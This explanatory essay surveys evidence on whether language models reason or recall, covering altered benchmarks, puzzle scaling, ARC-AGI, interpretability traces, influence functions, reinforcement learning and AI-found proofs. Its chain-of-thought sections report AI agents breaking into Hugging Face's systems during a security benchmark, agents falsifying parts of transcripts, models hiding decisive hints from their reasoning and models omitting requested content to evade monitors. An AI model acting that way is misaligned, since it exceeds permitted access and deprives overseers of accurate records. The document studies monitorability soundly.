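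A model might fail an altered task because it has ignored the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier question that depended on the rule, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, yet it did much worse on the altered tasks than on the familiar ones. It still mostly did better than chance, so some of its ability carried over.

The altered tasks were not always as easy as the originals. For example, sums have more digits on average in base 9 than in base 10. But difficulty doesn't explain why the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ordinary arithmetic but rarer. GPT-4 also did best with the altered guitar tuning that guitarists use most. Giving the models up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic but didn't close it. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning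 and reciting lie on a continuum, partly because the models that were better at the familiar tasks were usually better at the altered ones too. They expect that people would adapt to the new rules given enough time, but they didn't test any people.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that accuracy also depends on how probable the answer is. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical, so it shouldn't matter whether the message is a likely sentence. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when they were probable sequences of words and 13% when they were improbable. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if not.

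GPT-4's wrong answers were sometimes fluent sentences. It decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". That message used a shift of 12, which is over a hundred times rarer online than a shift of 13, and GPT-4 decoded the same sentence correctly with the common shift. McCoy and colleagues had predicted such errors because the models were trained to predict the next word. If a model works out some of the letters and guesses the rest, it will do better when the message is easy to guess.

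The group repeated several of the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1 did much better than earlier models but was still more accurate when the answer was probable. This training had therefore only weakened the effect.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

GSM8K is a set of over 8,000 primary-school word problems, old and widely used enough that many models have probably seen some of its test questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of these test questions into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It kept the numbers in a similar range so that the arithmetic would not get harder.

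Changing the names in the questions made little difference to the models' scores, but changing the numbers made more. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range of scores on the variants, which suggests that the original questions had leaked into the training data. But the drop from the originals to the variants was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, and for the small Llama3-8b. This is evidence against a basic limit of language models as the cause of the drop, since such a limit should have affected these two as well.

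Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that a model's score varied across sets of variants, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. This spread adds little evidence of fragile reasoning beyond the average score, because chance alone can produce one as large. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets will typically be 18 points apart.

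In a second experiment they added a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't. In an invented example, a baker makes 24 rolls in the morning and 18 in the afternoon, and five of them are slightly smaller than the rest. The baker has made 42 rolls, but a model that has learned to use every number in a school problem may subtract the five and answer 37. Clauses like this lowered scores by up to 65%. The models still struggled when the prompt contained several solved examples with the same kind of irrelevant information. This weakens the objection that the question is misleading because a pupil would also expect the five to matter, since the examples should have made it clear that some numbers don't. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were copying steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The result also fits a milder explanation, that the models could reason but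 were bad at deciding what to ignore.

Those models are now far behind the frontier, and newer ones do much better on similar questions. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice text questions, many of them trick questions that resemble familiar puzzles. Its makers meant it to show that ordinary people still beat the best models. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and a Claude Fable model has since scored 81.9%. The difference means very little with so few people, and the makers have crossed out the claim that people do better on their website.

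### A hypothetical fall from 92 to 80

Suppose a model answers 92 of 100 word problems correctly. Researchers change the numbers in every problem, and it then answers 80 correctly. If the two sets of questions were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 100 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.048, or 4.8 points

The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true fall could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 21.5 points.

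Since every altered question has an original, the researchers can do better by comparing them in pairs. Say the model got 14 questions right at first and wrong after the change, and 2 the other way round. The other 84 pairs, with the same result both times, say nothing about the direction of the change. The standard error is now:

√(14 + 2 − (14 − 2)² / 100) / 100 = 0.038, or 3.8 points

The interval narrows to about 4.5 to 19.5 points. If changing the numbers made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur about once in 240 such tests. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall, but the calculation can't show whether memorisation caused it.

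| Possible cause | Control | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Write 100 similar questions after the model's training data ended, and alter them in the same way | The new questions show a much smaller fall |
| Harder arithmetic | Give the model only the sums, without the stories | It also gets more of the altered sums wrong |
| Ambiguity | Have several people answer the altered questions separately | They disagree about the answers |
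| Prompt format | Run both versions in several formats | The size of the fall depends on the format |

The control for memorisation is the most important and the easiest to get wrong. If the model scores 90 on new questions it can't have seen and 79 after the researchers alter them, the alteration itself makes the questions harder, so memory is not the main cause of the drop. The date of the questions matters for the same reason as in InnovationEval, where later models had probably read the answer. Rewording is a weaker check because it only tests whether a model depends on the exact text. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) used it for a questionnaire that models might have seen in training. The reworded items gave almost identical average answers, with a correlation of 0.99, so the results did not depend on the published wording.

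Prompt format can affect accuracy more than changes to the problem do, at least for small models. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave models the same school science questions in 32 formats, which differed in wording, the order of the options and the number of solved examples. One model's accuracy varied by 26 points across the formats and another's by only 2.

Suppose the researchers now check the arithmetic and wording of all 100 altered questions. They discard 12, either because the model fails the sum when it is given without the word problem or because people disagree about the answer. Nine of the 12 are among the 14 that the model newly got wrong, and it answered the other three correctly both times. Of the 88 questions left, the model newly fails five and newly solves two. The fall is now 3.4 points, with an interval from about −2.4 to 9.3, so a result that looked like strong evidence of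 memorisation is now compatible with no memorisation. The check is fair only if it covers every question, because checking just the model's failures could shrink the fall but never increase it.

### Puzzles of rising size

Researchers can also make a puzzle bigger without changing its rules. A team at Apple did this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) with four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The team compared reasoning models with similar ordinary ones. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles and wrote less, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both scored zero. The team saw this as a fundamental limitation because more reasoning only delayed the collapse.

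A model's success rate on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse as discs are added even if its skill at each move stays the same. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has an 88% chance of solving the puzzle without an error with 7 discs, a 36% chance with 10, and less than a 2% chance with 12.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, makes several objections to the method. Models can write only a limited amount of text. If each move takes about ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a solution for 13 discs takes over 80,000, so a model limited to 64,000 will fail however well it can reason about the puzzle. In another puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs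 and a boat for three, this puzzle has no solution, but the automatic scoring counted these cases as failures by the model.

The reply also objects to measuring difficulty by the length of the solution. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but a simple rule determines each one, whereas a river crossing can take far fewer moves but much more search. The reply recommends accepting other forms of answer, such as a program that generates the moves. This avoids the output limit but again leaves it unclear whether the model is reasoning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could write from memory.

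Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues re-ran two of the puzzles later in 2025, in "Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking". Models no longer failed at river crossing when given only solvable instances, and they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when allowed to solve it in stages. Eight discs take only 255 moves, so the output limit can't fully explain the failures. Apple's result still shows only that the reasoning models of 2025 were unreliable at carrying out a long exact procedure by hand. This weakness is less serious than an inability to reason, and it matters less to a coding agent, which can write a program and run it.

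### Puzzles designed to be new

Altering a familiar problem always leaves some doubt about how much the old solution still helps. ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks based on Chollet's definition of intelligence, avoids this by using puzzles that are supposed to be new to every solver. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, has had to replace the benchmark twice. The table shows scores from ARC Prize's *Results* for models released in November 2026. Inkling 2 Small is a model from the company Thinking Machines.

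| Version | What the solver gets | What the designers wanted to rule out | GPT-6.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Coloured grids and a few solved examples | Skill at tasks the solver has practised | 98.5% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder grids of the same kind | Brute-force search through possible rules | 95.8% | 93.8% | 81.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | A game with no instructions or stated goal | Success that depends on being told what to do | 100% | 97.7% | 2.6% |

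The organisers replaced the first version partly because brute force could solve many of its tasks, which made them poor tests of general intelligence. Narrow methods also worked on the second version. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a narrow model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard in the 2026 competition. The winning system scored 91.25% on the private questions, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

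Contamination is possible even when the test questions are secret, because models can learn the style of the puzzles from public examples. ARC Prize (2025) noted in its analysis of that year's results that a model had referred to the correct colours in its reasoning, although its prompt contained only numbers. The model had evidently learned ARC's colour code in training.

ARC-AGI-3 still seemed out of reach in May 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with about 500 members of the public. On 96% of the levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. It wrote itself short notes in its own algebraic code, recording where objects were and what each control did. A lookup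 table could not have done this with an unfamiliar game. But the action count excludes any practice on similar games during training, and under Chollet's definition such practice would count against the model.

The score also depends heavily on the software around the model. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the "provider adapter", it also keeps its earlier reasoning. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with the adapter. The gap was similar for GPT-6.2 Astra, at 70.3% and 100%, and larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 49.8% and 97.5%, Faisal reports. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%. The Decoder attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier score of 7.8% to the loss of its reasoning after every action. Some of the low scores in the table may have the same cause.

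ARC Prize prefers the standard set-up for comparing companies' models, and thinks a future general intelligence should be able to succeed in it. The adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after each move. But even while losing most of its reasoning, the model scored 62.7%, which models couldn't do a few months earlier.

ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems. Faisal writes that it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. Those tasks would be closer to what InnovationEval tested.

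### Getting easy questions right every time

Most of these benchmarks measure how often a model succeeds on a single attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures whether models succeed every time on questions that are easy for people. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants.

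The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and each could solve at least one question in every family. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%, and scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result.

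The stricter standard explains much of this fall. A model that answers 97% of questions correctly and makes its mistakes at random will get four in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the variants confuse the models. It doesn't show memorisation either, because Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and did not compare old ones with altered ones. They also kept only original questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general.

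The result still matters for long tasks. If a research agent makes 200 judgements and gets each one right 99% of the time, it has a 13% chance of making no mistakes, so it has to notice and correct its errors.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of basic vision, found the same weakness on harder material. Counting accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, and eight models all failed 16% of the questions in each of three runs. The models' overall scores improved faster than their counting.

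These errors make visual puzzles a poor test of reasoning unless researchers can distinguish them from mistakes in reasoning. *TuringSpace* (2026) attempted this by classifying the causes of failure in interactive puzzles, many of which involve three-dimensional scenes. Misreading the picture caused 57.1% of the failures, and mistakes in reasoning caused 35.5%. Even in tasks that required mentally rotating, folding or cutting an object, 35 of the 63 failures came from misreading. A model that misjudges which of two blocks is nearer can give the wrong answer even if its reasoning is sound. Researchers can check whether misreading is the cause by describing the same scene in words and seeing whether the score recovers.

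## What do a model's internals and training show about how it reaches answers?

Changing a familiar problem can show that a model's method is too narrow, but a correct answer can come from a general procedure, a formula that happens to fit, or memory. Researchers can narrow down the source by examining the network's internal computation or identifying the training data that led to the answer. They can do this almost completely for tiny networks and only in part for a commercial model from 2024. For the strongest current models, most of the evidence comes from what they write or what they can do without writing anything.

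### Memorising first, generalising later

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 112, with sums starting again from 0 after 112, like hours on a clock. For example, 100 + 50 is 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call "grokking". Memorizing sums could not produce this jump, because the network had never seen the answers to those pairs.

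Nanda and colleagues worked out the new method from the network's weights. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, adds two numbers by combining their rotations, and compares the result with every possible answer. For the numbers a and b, a candidate answer c gets roughly this score:

score(c) = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113) over a few values of k

If c is correct, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. The network mainly used five frequencies (values of k): 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2. With k = 1 alone, the two would score 1 and 0.998, a very small gap for a network to rely on.

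To check this explanation, the researchers deleted parts of the network's signal. Deleting the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved it. They then repeated the deletions on copies of the network saved during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network did not need the five frequencies for the pairs it had trained on, because it had memorized the answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it depended on them increasingly, though its accuracy on new pairs barely changed. That accuracy rose sharply only in the next few thousand passes, as weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, removed the memorized answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, describes those answers as noise that had been hampering the general method.

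So for thousands of passes, the network contained both memorised answers and a general procedure. Anyone who tested it on new pairs after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised, although most of the procedure was already there. The network never generalised without weight decay or a similar rule. When it had enough training data, it generalised without a delay.

The procedure works for any pair of numbers on this clock, but it could not extend to a larger clock because the network has no way to represent the number 113. We also can't infer from one network's method how another does the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that different training settings produce different circuits for modular addition, and looks for a more abstract algorithm that those circuits share. Three years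 after Nanda and colleagues identified these frequencies, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) was still working out why training finds them.

### Tracing an answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Language models are much harder to analyse, partly because each of their neurons responds to many unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers trained a substitute for part of the network that uses 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". The researchers traced how features influenced one another as the model reached an answer, then tested their findings by strengthening or suppressing the same features in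 the original model.

Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could be working out the state first, or repeating a sentence from its training data. The trace showed features for Texas becoming active between the prompt and the answer, although the prompt doesn't mention Texas. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated the ones for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". A stored link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer, so the model did use the intermediate step. But the trace also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin active at the same time.

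This comes close to meeting the process criterion for reasoning, because the answer depends on a part that can be swapped for another of the same kind. However, when the researchers substituted places that were not US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer.

Haiku also uses parallel routes for addition. Given 36 + 59, one route estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses a memorised table of last digits, in which 6 and 9 give 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. Schools teach a different method, but it also relies on memorised sums of single digits. Both methods combine remembered facts to add pairs of numbers that may be new to the model or the child.

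The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text with no obvious sum. In one scientific citation, Haiku used it to predict the publication year of a journal's volume 36. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Haiku was therefore reusing a memorised fact as part of a calculation, which makes the whole process hard to classify as either recall or reasoning.

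Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The substitute model doesn't match the original exactly, and the researchers couldn't interpret the difference. They also took the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, as given. Some traces were unclear. Haiku suggested asking a breathless patient with swollen ankles about chest pain, a sensible question, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had weighed one diagnosis against another.

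The published examples are also cases where the method worked. They show that Haiku sometimes takes intermediate steps, but not how often. Where the method failed, Haiku may have taken the same kind of steps in a form the method can't detect, or it may have combined several shortcuts without any intermediate steps.

Interpretability research has had trouble keeping up with newer systems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's ..." (quoted in Henry 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*), meaning behaviours that involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. That includes nearly everything an AI research agent does.

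### The documents behind an answer

Another approach is to ask which training documents made a model answer as it did. The exact test would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare the answers, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

- ∇L is how the model's error on the document changes when each weight changes slightly.
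- ∇f is how the log-probability of the model's answer changes when each weight changes slightly.
- H describes how strongly the rest of the training data holds the weights in place, so multiplying by H⁻¹ reduces the effect of changes that the other data would resist.

A positive score means the document made the answer more likely. A score of 1 means it raised the answer's log-probability by 1, making the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

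Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated these scores for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line between two points or solving linear equations. For each question, they ranked the same 5 million documents by influence.

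The answers to factual questions appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were about 7% and zero, even though the sample did contain answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents outside the top 500 that contained at least one of the steps.

Documents that demonstrated a method mattered more. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that explained how to calculate a slope or calculated one in code. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others with different numbers, while documents that helped with one factual question rarely helped with another. Ruis and colleagues think this overlap came partly from the way the steps were laid out, but mostly from the procedure.

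The researchers could rank only a small sample of the training data, so they may have missed rare documents that contained the answers and had a strong influence. They consider this unlikely for such simple sums, especially since the influential documents they did find were clearly relevant. They also left out fine-tuning and chose types of problem that the models usually got right. The same models might well rely on recall for harder problems, or for benchmark questions that appear many times in their training data.

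Changing the training data is a more direct test than estimating its influence. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training transformers first on sequences generated by simple algorithms significantly improved particular algorithmic skills. This supports the view that models can learn procedures from examples. But the slope formula was in the training data, so a model that applies it to new points is using a known method. Neither study tests whether a model can come up with a method that wasn't in its training data.

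### Does written reasoning reveal the real process?

A chain of thought is much easier to study than weights or millions of documents, but it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect the computation that led to the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The trace showed that it had instead used the estimate and the table of last digits. The model had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had learned to add through a separate process. Haiku gave this explanation after it had answered, though, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and could help produce it.

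In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether chains of thought are faithful by planting hints in prompts. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but switches to C when the prompt includes a note that an expert chose C. The note evidently caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought would mention it. The researchers found that reasoning models often used such hints without mentioning them. OpenAI has since built similar tests, in which researchers change something in an agent's environment and check whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought why the agent's behaviour changed.

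Experiments with planted hints show that a chain of thought can omit a decisive influence, but they don't show that the steps it includes play no part in reaching the answer. Copying a hinted answer takes almost no computation, so the model doesn't need to write anything down. For a long calculation, it may need to store intermediate results in the text, because the network performs only a limited number of operations before each word. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) similarly describes written reasoning as an imperfect record that often correlates meaningfully with the actual process.

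The record is less trustworthy if an agent has a reason to alter it. In July 2026, agents running a security benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and did not report examining the model's internals.

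### The "mirage" experiment

Even a chain of thought that does produce the answer may only imitate the reasoning in the training data. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), by Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues, tested this with models trained from scratch in an artificial environment. The researchers knew exactly what the models had seen, so they could tell whether a test problem had appeared in training. They then changed the task, the problem length or the question format.

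In a simplified example, a model learns to write out the steps for reversing a four-letter string and for moving each letter one place along the alphabet. The researchers could then test the model by asking for both operations in a row, giving it a six-letter string, or wording the request differently. They found that written reasoning became unreliable as the tests moved away from the training data, and called it a "brittle mirage".

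Zhao's models were trained on a very narrow range of examples, which could make any learner brittle. A frontier model's training covers so many tasks, lengths and formats that far fewer questions fall outside it. The experiment therefore shows that writing out steps doesn't guarantee a general method, but it can't show that large models lack one. It also doesn't conflict with the modular-addition result, because Nanda's network generalised to new pairs of the same kind, whereas Zhao's models were tested on tasks, lengths and formats that differed from their training.

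If the mirage account applied fully to frontier models, they should also do badly at puzzles unlike any in their training. GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, is hard to explain that way, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how similar the model's training tasks were to those games. The account is still a plausible description of how models fail on problems that really are unfamiliar.

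### Solving problems without writing

Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out steps. In a June 2026 study, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before answering. GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes.

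This horizon had doubled about every 373 days since 2019, though the confidence interval runs from 167 to 691 days. METR's horizon for software tasks, where models may write as much as they like, had doubled about every 182 days. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to longer written reasoning. Their figures are approximate because a Claude model estimated many of the human times. Some of the questions also test recall, so the horizon is an imperfect measure of reasoning.

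A larger jump came with GPT-6 Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December that Astra, without written working, had solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model it had tested before managed problems that would take about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. At the pace Ward and colleagues measured, a rise from 6 to 40 minutes would take nearly three years. The two studies used different problems, so this comparison is only a rough guide to how unusual the jump was. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the study itself, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

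OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes better unwritten reasoning to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and to certain changes in the network's design. A "looped" transformer, for example, passes information through some of its layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes each word. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, discusses rumours that Astra has this design, but questions whether it would explain why the model's reasoning is less visible.

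OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. Similarly, when AISI told models to leave particular things out of their reasoning, recent models did so better than older ones, though they still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words.

These results count against the idea that a model's only real reasoning is the text it writes. But without written working, it is harder to tell whether a correct answer came from many internal steps or from recognising a similar problem. The time a person would need, whether six minutes or forty, doesn't show which, because a problem that is hard for a person may be easy for a model trained on many like it. Researchers would have to trace the network or use problems written after its training, and tracing is least developed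 for the models that can solve such problems without written working.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning produced the reasoning models, so it matters whether this training teaches them new ways to solve problems or makes them use existing ones more often. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues, compared models before and after the training by letting them try each problem many times. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then:

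chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model, one that has not yet had reinforcement learning, solves problem A in 20% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 95% and never solves B. The average share of the two problems solved, before or after training, then depends on how many attempts the model gets at each.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
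|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 47.5% |
| 16 | 62% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that, in several families of models, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up or overtook them when given many attempts. They concluded that all the trained models' lines of reasoning were already present in the base models, and that the trained models had lost some that were needed for other problems.

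*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this as a description of standard training and explains why it happens. A model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, yet those are the problems it would need to learn from to gain new abilities. If an attempt succeeds once in 10,000 tries, a batch of eight has less than a 0.1% chance of containing a success. A curriculum avoids this by raising the difficulty in stages. If practice on easier problems raised the success rate to 5%, about a third of the batches would contain a success, and the model could start learning from them. The paper reports that models trained with a curriculum solved problems that the base model could not solve in the same large number of attempts.

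So the limit that Yue and colleagues found seems to come from a way of training, not from reinforcement learning in general. It also depends on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. A base model that succeeds once in a million attempts will almost certainly fail a test that allows 1,000, so if training then raises its success rate to 50%, it looks like the model has gained a new ability. If the test allowed enough attempts, the same improvement would count as making an old ability more reliable.

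Large values of k can also overstate the base model's ability. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including it, so someone has to check the working as well as the answer. The test also requires a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Leading companies don't usually release one, so outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison on the strongest systems, which have had far more of this training than the models of early 2025.

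Greater reliability alone can let a model complete new tasks, because a long task gives it many chances to make a mistake. In AI research, the value of reliability also depends on how many attempts an agent can make. A good idea that turns up once in 256 attempts is useful in the nanoGPT speedrun, where a program scores every attempt, but not to an agent that has no automatic score or has compute for only a few experiments.

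## What do AI's new mathematical proofs show about reasoning?

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that nobody had proved before. This is better evidence of reasoning than most benchmark scores, because an open problem has no published answer that could leak into the training data. A proof also has to justify every step, and a computer can check each one. But a correct proof doesn't show where its method came from. The model might have found it in published papers, or people might have supplied it from unpublished work.

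### What a computer can check

Many of the new proofs have a version written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. In *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Yates (2026) calls this a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing.

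People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about. In Lean's main library, for example, any number divided by zero is zero, so a careless translation of a claim about fractions could change its meaning. But people only have to read the statement, which can be short even when the proof is long. The formal statement for a 199-page OpenAI proof from October is nine lines long and uses the library's existing definitions, which leaves little room for error.

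### Results from May to November

The run of results began on 20 May, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The computer-checked proof shows that they can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians have sometimes used awkward forces to make fluids behave oddly, but the prize problem requires a smooth one. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in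 88 hours, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). If they all worked throughout, their combined running time was about a century.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider such corrections normal at the frontier of mathematics. Later that month, OpenAI solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

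On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step is valid. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force. Terence Tao described that proof in a post that month.

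Few people had expected this pace. Williams reports that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050.

### Is it only a search for counterexamples?

A single exception disproves a claim about all numbers or all shapes, and a machine can find one by trying candidates without any insight into why the claim fails. Euler conjectured in 1769 that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five others, but in 1966 a computer search found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. If AI's recent successes were all counterexamples found this way, they would be much weaker evidence of reasoning.

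djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tested this idea by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 fell in the six months to early December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. So the claim that AI succeeds only at finding counterexamples is wrong. The difference between a fifth and a quarter is too small to show that AI relies on them less than people do.

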